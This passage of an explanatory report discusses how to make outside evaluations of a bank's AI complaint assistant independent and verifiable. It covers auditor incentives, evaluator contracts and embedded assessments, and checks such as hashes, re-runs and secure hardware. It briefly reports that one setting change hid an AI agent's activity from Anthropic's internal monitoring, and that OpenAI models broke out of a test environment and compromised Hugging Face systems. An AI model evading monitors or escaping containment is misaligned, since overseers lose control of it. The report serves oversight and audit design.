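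This is more expensive if the evaluator sells the same test to several banks. In that case, the evaluator could disclose a random sample of the failures. If five of the 24 marks are wrong, a sample of eight has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, and the contract can require a full review if one error is confirmed. The bank would need only four of the 24 marks overturned to pass.

A neutral person whom both sides accepted before the test, such as a retired complaints ombudsman, could carry out that review. The reviewer would sign a confidentiality agreement, read all 24 complaints with the replies and rules, and report only how many marks should stand. Neither side would have to trust the other's reading of the complaints policy, though the reviewer would need to know the policy well.

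For sensitive tests, ISED suggests providing a description of how the evaluator built and checked the items, and perhaps some synthetic examples. These help a reader judge the method but not contest a particular mark. The same is true of publishing the software without the questions. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) does this with its benchmark, although it also invites other researchers to request the questions.

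Some disputes can come up before the run, when they are easier to settle. The evaluator can show the bank 20 practice complaints that will not count towards the score, with their marking rules. If the bank thinks an apology without a reference number should pass, the two sides can settle that before anyone knows the score.

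## What makes an outside assessment independent?

The evaluator that counted 376 acceptable answers wrote the complaints, sent them itself and kept its marking rules secret, but it hopes the bank will hire it again next year.

That hope can change the result without any dishonesty. Suppose 366 of the 400 replies are clearly good, 14 are clearly bad and 20 could go either way. If the evaluator counts half of the doubtful replies as good, it reports 376 and the bank fails. If it gives the bank the benefit of the doubt on 14 of them, it reports 380 and the bank passes. A reviewer who looked at any one of those 14 marks would probably accept it.

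An assessment is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can influence how the evaluator reaches its verdict or who gets to read it. Each part of independence described below leaves some evidence that readers can check, unlike a report's bare claim to be independent.

### Seven parts of independence

| Part | What a reader can ask for | Does sending the prompts secure it? |
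|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Who chose it, and a list of any other tests that the customer started or commissioned | No |
| Payment | The amount, the payer and the date it fell due | No |
| Choice of method | The dated test plan, with any changes and who asked for them | Partly; the customer still decides access and time |
| Control of analysis | Who holds the transcripts and marks, and who edited the draft | Partly; the evaluator has its own records |
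| Right to publish | The contract's clauses on approval and redaction | No |
| Other business | What else the evaluator sells to the customer, and any shareholdings | No |
| Job moves | Where the evaluator's staff worked before, and any limits on where they may go next | No |

The choice of evaluator matters even when every evaluator sends its own prompts and marks the answers fairly. If the bank secretly hires five evaluators and shows its supervisor only the most favorable report, it gains about as much as it would by running the test itself five times and submitting the best result.

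Running the test can even make an evaluator more dependent on the customer, because it needs accounts, a test copy and helpful staff, all of which the customer can withdraw. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it produced its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let companies leave the pilot silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions.

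Job moves are harder to regulate. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, as well as rotating staff between reviews. They acknowledge that few people can do this work, so a ban on anyone with past ties to an AI company would exclude much of the expertise, and that a new team has to learn the customer's systems from scratch. They expect disclosure to matter most in practice.

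### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how payment affects auditors was run in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit. Before the experiment, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

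The rules already included some safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimated the visits and laboratory work would cost for most plants, so auditors were evidently often skipping some of the required readings.

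With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced return visits to check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
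- From the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, presumably because such readings drew less attention. A supervisor that receives reports on dozens of banks could look for a similar cluster of scores just above the pass mark.

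The new system reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one, so the improvement does not seem to come from using different auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

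Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. They also can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

The bank's case differs from Gujarat's in two other ways. A chimney's emissions have a true value, but whether a letter's apology is good enough is partly a matter of opinion, so a second marker who disagrees with the first has not necessarily caught the first one cheating. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest audits, whereas most AI testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator can decline to take part.

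Back-checks are easier for AI tests, however, because a transcript stays the same, while a plant's emissions may change between visits. At five minutes each, a second evaluator could re-mark 80 of the bank's 400 replies, chosen at random, in under seven hours. If the first evaluator had wrongly passed eight replies, the sample would have about a five-in-six chance of including at least one of them.

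The price of an audit is also worth checking. Reading all 400 transcripts takes about 33 hours, so an evaluator who quotes for ten hours of staff time cannot be planning to read them all.

### The comparison with credit ratings

Critics of the present market for AI evaluation often point to the credit-rating agencies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. In this account, securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when house prices collapsed.

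Research on ratings gives this some support. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of one agency whose internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A defender of today's AI evaluators can reply that many are non-profits, which can afford to lose a client and would lose their standing if they flattered one. These evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

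This is a fair answer for METR, though non-profits still need access. It works less well for the bank's evaluator, which is probably a commercial firm with a few banks as clients. But the bank's supervisor can ask for the transcripts and have someone regrade them, so it doesn't have to rely on the verdict the way investors relied on a rating.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to payment in advance, a reform that would be easy to copy. The bank could pay its evaluator in full before testing starts, so that a failing score cannot delay the fee. The evaluator would still depend on the bank's goodwill for its next contract.

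### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The forum had promised a new standard for its public launch in San Diego, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation from Transluce, the non-profit research lab that hosted the event.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of the work and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report which arrangement applied. SecureBio decides how to test and controls the interpretation and write-up. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess something important, it says so in its public report.

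Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. When results are suitable for the public, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that readers do not see its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections.

Kalkar and colleagues report the forum's guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it. They propose a further rule, borrowed from US law on financial audits, that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. If the bank's evaluator finds 24 bad replies, it might be tempted to sell the bank a project to fix them, and it would then have a reason to find that the project worked.

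SecureBio's account includes no rule about who chooses the evaluator, which is understandable because an evaluator can hardly impose one. It also describes no outside check on whether members follow the standard. In conformity assessment terms, SecureBio's statement that it follows AEF-1 is a first-party declaration.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) agrees with AEF-1 on payment. The company offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

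The excerpts and AEF-1 differ greatly on publication. Under the excerpts, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after the company reviews the text and approves it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work the evaluator produced using them, and the terms of the agreement.

Another excerpt names the parties differently, so it may come from a different agreement. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows a researcher's non-commercial publication to include results from the version OpenAI has released to the public. An evaluator with those terms could repeat its test after the launch and publish the new results. That would not help if OpenAI never released the tested version, or released a different one.

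OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons for its approval right. Evaluators learn things about unreleased models that competitors would like to know, and a company that could not control this information would probably share less of it. OpenAI also lists work that was published after its review, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1.

The objection is that requiring OpenAI's approval gives the company more power than it needs to protect trade secrets and correct mistakes. For those purposes, it needs to be able to remove the secrets and point out the mistakes, but not to stop a whole report. The published excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval. The list of published reports can't show how OpenAI uses this power either, because it leaves out any reports that OpenAI turned down.

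Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that the company controls the terms whether it hires the evaluator or only gives it access. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". She runs a company in the same field, which may affect her view, but METR's account of its own restraint supports her claim.

A rule that protects only confidential information can also keep too much from the supervisor. Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer the highest compensation the bank is prepared to offer. The figure is a business secret, but the supervisor needs to know that the assistant revealed it. The contract should let the bank remove the figure but require the evaluator to report the leak.

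### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the argument about publication moved to a new arrangement, the *embedded assessment*. Charnock and colleagues define it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices.

In the first such exercise, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting disguised an agent's activity, so that monitoring largely missed it. METR thought nobody was likely to find this flaw without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which this access provided.

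METR gave the full 26-page report only to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff (METR, 2026). METR as an organisation therefore had limited ability to check its employee's analysis, although it published more detailed findings in May.

The next exercise followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not query the model involved.

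METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It could afford to refuse, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Refusing a fee did not remove the pressure, however, as the two organisations said they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after an incident, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings.

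In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators who could publish key findings without editorial control by the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. A voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House endorsed independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from the evaluators demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

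Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, as it usually does, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

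Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees got equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, but could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The table compares the publication terms of these arrangements.

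| Arrangement | Who decides whether findings appear | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI | Anything it treats as confidential, including results from unreleased models |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The evaluator | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |
| METR's risk report on four companies, 2026 | METR, though a company could leave the pilot silently | Non-public information, which METR could contest |
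| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | The evaluators, at least for an agreed description of the work's scope and terms | Any other non-public information |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic | Anything, since it must approve the report |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers | The evaluator | Information covered by redaction rights, whose use the evaluator can challenge in public |

SecureBio is in Anthropic's lowest tier for now. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. That tier's requirement for approval to publish does not fit well with AEF-1 as SecureBio itself explains it. The tiers also let Anthropic promote an evaluator after seeing its first review. Even if Anthropic judges only competence and discretion, an evaluator that wants promotion has a reason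 to go easy on the company in that review.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. Developers could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the report would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board. They also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. This might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they could then use it to block the reports that matter most.

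Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time can become sympathetic to its staff, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should regularly review the findings. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague from management in the room, and an evaluator that can work for only one company at a time depends on that company more.

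### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on what the company's staff are willing to tell it. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account, and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

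The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document to explain a risk may also be breaking a company rule on sensitive information. Whatever happened, staff at other companies may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

A contract can reduce that hesitation by naming the staff whom the evaluator may question, the subjects they may discuss and the documents they may share. It can also bar the company from punishing anyone for an answer within those limits. Charnock and colleagues add that it should preserve whistleblowers' legal rights. The engineer who can tell the bank's evaluator why the filter was off one day in March needs the same protection.

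### Who pays if the customer does not choose?

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic said it is doing this because the matter is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Pooling the money weakens the link between one company's fee and one evaluator's verdict. But if the developers can stop contributing or influence who runs the fund, evaluators will still depend on them as a group.

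Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the payments to be compulsory, as part of a system of licensed verification bodies. A law would require companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would hold the money and assign a qualified evaluator to each job under published rules, and a committee would oversee the assignments. Companies could not choose their evaluator, but could object to one because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, such as delivering the evidence, and would not need to see the findings. Evaluators would not earn more for finding more failures, because that would bias them towards finding failures.

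Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto them. The plan closely resembles the Gujarat experiment, with assigned evaluators, central payment and outside checks.

Existing institutions offer models for funding independent assessment, and their weaknesses are also instructive. Meta set up a trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, to pay for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more. In the United States, public companies must pay fees that support the body overseeing their auditors, and those that don't pay face legal action. This funding is more secure because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

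Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their AI proposal needs do not exist yet or have no mandate for the work. Most of the paper's authors belong to organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from compulsory funding. A fund would also make evaluators dependent on its administrator for future work, though an administrator has less interest than a bank in a passing score.

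Without waiting for a law, ten banks with similar assistants could each pay the same fee in advance to a trade association, which would draw an evaluator for each bank by lot from a list of qualified firms. The association would keep a fifth of the money for re-marking. The banks would still control the list, so they might ask their supervisor to approve it.

Where the law allows it, a supervisor can choose the assessor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person, and can choose that expert itself. The firm pays for the review whether or not the authority chooses the expert.

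## How can a test run by the customer be checked?

Even an evaluator chosen by the supervisor may have to use answers that bank staff produced, because the bank will not open its systems for long or allows only a few outside requests a day. The evaluator must then check whether the 400 replies in the file came from the assistant, whether the assistant ran on the agreed settings, and whether the bank ran the test only once. Some ways of checking take an hour, while others need special processors.

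None of these checks gives certainty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank outside audits of AI developers by four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The bank's evaluator can still set up the test so that faking a result would take several people and several matching forgeries.

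### A registered plan and a fingerprint

The easiest check is to preregister the test. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, evaluators submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a time-stamped repository before they collect any data, and explain every deviation afterwards. The bank's plan would specify 400 items, one attempt at each, a pass mark of 380 and a rule for replies that time out. Neither side could then change the pass mark or drop awkward items after seeing the score, though the plan wouldn't prove that the bank had followed it.

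A *hash* can show whether a file has changed. It is a short code that a standard program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same code, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same code. Before the run, the evaluator sends the bank the hash of its items and scoring rules, and the bank sends the hash of its configuration. The hashes do not reveal the files' contents, but in a dispute each side can hand over its file and let the other recompute the hash. Both should add a long random string to their files before hashing them, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of six settings, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

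The bank should send the hash of its model before it receives the test items. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification procedure in which the company sees the audit questions before it commits to a model, so it could choose a model that suits those questions.

The bank can hash its instructions, complaints policy, filter settings and harness, but it has only the supplier's version name for the rented model. A matching hash also doesn't show that the running assistant loaded those files.

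Hashes can also help a supervisor check the evaluator. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes that reviewers see small random portions of a secret test in a form they cannot copy, compare them with the published hash, and get the whole test once the organiser retires it. The supervisor could read 20 of the 400 complaints this way, provided the evaluator had hashed each one separately.

Reuel and colleagues recommend mentioning such hashes in reports and disclosing whether anyone tested earlier versions without reporting the results. The bank could make the second disclosure in one signed sentence. The statement would prove nothing, but staff who would quietly repeat a test may hesitate to sign a false statement for their supervisor.

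### Late release and a witness

If the bank receives the items only when the run starts, its staff can't tune the assistant to them beforehand. A deadline for sending the hash of the answer file also leaves them little time to read and rewrite replies by hand. For example, if the assistant takes 15 seconds per reply and handles ten complaints at a time, it finishes the whole set in ten minutes, and the bank could be given 15 minutes to send the hash. Staff could still send the same items to five copies of the assistant at once and keep the best file.

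A witness makes that harder. The witness asks the operator to hash the configuration, compares the result with the code the bank sent earlier, watches the script start once and notes the hash of the answer file when it closes. Without the last step, the witness can vouch for the session but not for the file that arrives the next day. A witness in the room can also ask what else is running, while one watching a shared screen sees only the window the bank chooses to share. Neither can see a routing rule that sends test accounts to a special version.

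*LLM Olympiad* (2026), which proposes a sealed exam for language models, explains why secret tasks, a standard test procedure and frozen systems should be combined. Secret tasks alone still let a developer pick a favourable test procedure, and a standard procedure alone still allows contamination. Neither prevents selective reporting unless participants first freeze their systems and commit to them.

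### Logs that reveal later changes

An ordinary log is a text file that an administrator can edit. In a *hash chain*, each entry also contains the hash of everything before it:

*h_i* = H(*h_(i−1)*, *r_i*)

Here *r_i* is the record of item *i*, and H is the hash program. If someone later changes reply 37, *h_37* and every code after it, up to *h_400*, also change. The bank sends *h_400* to the evaluator as soon as the run ends, and from then on it cannot alter any reply unnoticed. The chain does not protect against a bank that edits the replies before writing them to the log.

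The model supplier's log can fill part of that gap, because it records what the model sent before the bank's software processed it. Where the supplier's text and the returned text differ, the bank has to show that its filter made the change. The supplier can also count requests, which helps show how many times the test was run. If the assistant calls the model twice for each of 400 complaints, one run makes 800 calls and ten runs make 8,000.

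The bank has to arrange logging in advance. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an online article by noze, says that request logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, and calls logs the level of proof available in production today. If the bank administers the storage that holds the logs, the evaluator should ask the supplier directly to confirm the number of requests. Under a zero-retention agreement the supplier may have no text to compare, though it presumably still counts requests for billing. A bank could also hide extra runs in a second account.

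### Re-running 60 of the 400

Suppose the assistant earned 372 passes, and staff rewrote 8 of the 28 bad replies to reach 380. After receiving the file, the evaluator picks 60 items at random and has the bank run them again in front of a witness. It misses the fraud only if all eight altered items are among the 340 that it did not pick. The chance of that is

(340/400) × (339/399) × (338/398) × … × (333/393) = 0.27,

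with eight factors, one for each altered item. The evaluator therefore catches at least one alteration about 73 per cent of the time. Since a cheat turns failures into passes, it is slightly better to draw the 60 from the 380 reported passes, which raises the figure to 75 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take 124 of the 400 items. The evaluator must choose the sample after the bank has handed over the file, or the bank could leave those items alone.

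This calculation assumes that the assistant gives the same reply twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one open model produced 80 different outputs, although the model always took the most likely next token. Computers round the results when they add long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost equally likely. According to *LLM-42* (2026), such changes are rare, and replies diverge mainly because all the tokens after the first changed one depend on it.

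An organisation that runs its own model can remove most of this variation. *MarginGate* (2026) restored identical output for two open models by rechecking only the steps where the leading tokens were nearly tied, which were 15 to 19 per cent of the total. The paper covers only the case where the model always picks the most likely token.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method allows for some variation and also works when the model samples at random. Many systems pick each token by adding random noise, generated from a number called a seed, to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the evaluator has the same model and seed, it can run a returned reply through the model and check whether each token is the one the seeded system would have picked. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when both sides are honest. A rewritten sentence should produce a cluster of mismatches.

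Earlier methods compare the model's internal activations and cannot detect this kind of forgery, because a cheat can write any text, run the model over it and report activations that match. The seed method avoids this problem, but it needs the model's weights, so the bank's evaluator can't use it on a rented closed model.

For a rented model, the evaluator can compare the marks on replies instead of their wording. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the assistant always passes 360 items, always fails 16 and passes the other 24 half the time. The evaluator re-runs its 60 items once, then tries each failed item nine more times. An item that passes half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing all ten attempts, so if an item originally marked as a pass does so, the result needs explaining. The person or program that marks the new replies should not know the old marks. *Who Verifies the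 Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot in which language models acting as judges changed some scores once they were no longer blind.

Under this rule, the 73 per cent still holds if the bank rewrote replies to items that the assistant always fails. If it rewrote replies to items that the assistant passes half the time, the new replies will often pass and nothing will look wrong. But the bank had no need to forge replies to those items, because it could have asked the assistant again.

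### One genuine run out of many

Re-running the test does not catch a bank that made ten runs and returned the best, because every reply in the file is genuine. If the assistant's true pass rate is 93 per cent and the best file shows 380 passes out of 400, a re-run of 60 items will give about 56 passes where the file suggests 57. Even a full second run, on fresh items, would be expected to give only eight fewer passes than the file, and the difference between two honest runs of the same assistant has a standard deviation of about seven. Picking the best run raises the score only when replies vary between runs, which is also when re-running is least reliable as a check.

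The evaluator needs to know how many runs took place. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI research agents in which the tester registers the whole procedure in advance and fixes a total allowance for false positives. Every run that starts uses up part of the allowance, even if it crashes.

The bank's plan could also raise the pass mark with the number of attempts. The assistant with a true rate of 93 per cent had a 6.6 per cent chance of reaching 380 in one run on fresh items. If the bank wants two attempts and the mark rises to 382, the chance of passing at least once is 5.1 per cent. With ten attempts and a mark of 385, it is 4.2 per cent. The rule works only if the bank declares all its runs. The evaluator can enforce this when each run uses fresh items, because the bank has to ask it for each new set. For repeats on the same set, the main evidence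 is the supplier's count of requests.

### Which model answered?

The bank might also use a better model for the test than the one its customers get. The evaluator can look for this in the text of the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service under suspicion and one from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies, their test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes

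average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

The result is close to zero if the same model wrote both sets of replies. To see how large it could get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as compression of the model's weights. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

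Providers could evade such a test if they recognised it, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed one whose queries look like ordinary traffic (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). Both tests struggle when a provider swaps models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tried adapted versions of both on 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a cheaper model. With alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither detected the swaps.

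API-TAIL's own test measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical replies. It adjusts for differences that affect all replies, such as a higher temperature, and counts the replies that are still far from typical. In 13 of 16 comparisons it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 per cent on 26 honest services. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. But the test detected nothing in one comparison, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer.

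API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights. The bank's evaluator could instead use *KBF* (2026), which compares a suspect service with the supplier's official one and identifies each model by the limits of its knowledge. In its trial, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarm on 16 unchanged services. The evaluator would have to give the official model the bank's instructions too, since they change the replies.

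These tests can confirm that the model matches, but they do not check the filter or the customer records. They would also miss eight rewritten replies, or 2 per cent of the file. At 5 per cent substitution, the lowest rate tested, API-TAIL's chance of detection ranged from zero to 96 per cent, depending on the substitute.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. This signed statement, called a *hardware attestation*, lets an outsider who trusts the manufacturer check which software started on the chip, even if the customer owns the machine.

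The signature covers the software, so the software has to hash everything it loads later. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that does this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The evaluator sends encrypted items and scoring code to the sealed area, and the developer sends an encrypted model. The software runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the items to the score. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

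Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have their own sealed mode, which adds much less overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts this overhead at under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay for users and advises measuring the overhead separately for each model.

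*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first such test of a company's closed model on another organisation's secret items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered items that came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had not been processed by any model before. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the items and judged the answers. The software lets each side inspect the other's code before approving the run. Secret passages of code can stay hidden if they call only functions that cannot send data out.

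In practice, the test still required some trust in Google. Gemini needed proprietary code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source to check it. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software. They say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

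The bank would need its supplier to run the model in this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the written instructions. Such a policy would cover more of the bank's configuration than a version name does, but not a filter or customer database outside the sealed area. Anyone relying on the method must still trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's physical security. The bank could also make ten attested runs and submit only one, unless the sealed program publishes a record each time it starts.

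### Mathematical proof

A company can also attach a mathematical proof that a particular model, fixed by a hash-like commitment, produced a given reply to a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation or trusting a chip maker. If the proof doesn't reveal anything else, such as the model's weights, it is called a *zero-knowledge proof*.

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for a test like the bank's. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving the text still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. If each of the bank's 400 items fitted into 4,096 tokens, proving them all would take about ten hours and cost about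 $26. The proofs would fill more than 50 gigabytes, and an evaluator could check them in about two hours on one processor core.

The bank would have to run a model with public weights, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. It would also have to give its customers the version that Sable can prove, which uses only whole numbers. That version picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. It scores 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the original scores 83.2 per cent.

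Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and has proved replies from a model with 400 billion parameters. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the company has cut short still passes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the model as it normally runs, by checking random samples of the calculation. At the default setting, a provider could skip or replace just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song states that small changes to the text may go undetected at any setting, so the bank might be able to delete one sentence that promises a refund without being caught.

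Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's own calculation, not the account look-up or the filter. A customer could also prove ten runs and submit only the best.

### A procedure for the bank

| What the bank could do | What would reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Load settings other than those agreed | Hash of the configuration, compared in front of a witness; hardware attestation | A registered plan alone |
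| Tune the assistant to the items | Late release; items that the bank never runs | Attestation; mathematical proof |
| Return the best of several runs | The supplier's count of requests | Re-running a sample; attestation; mathematical proof |
| Rewrite a few replies | Re-running a sample; the supplier's log | A test of which model answered |
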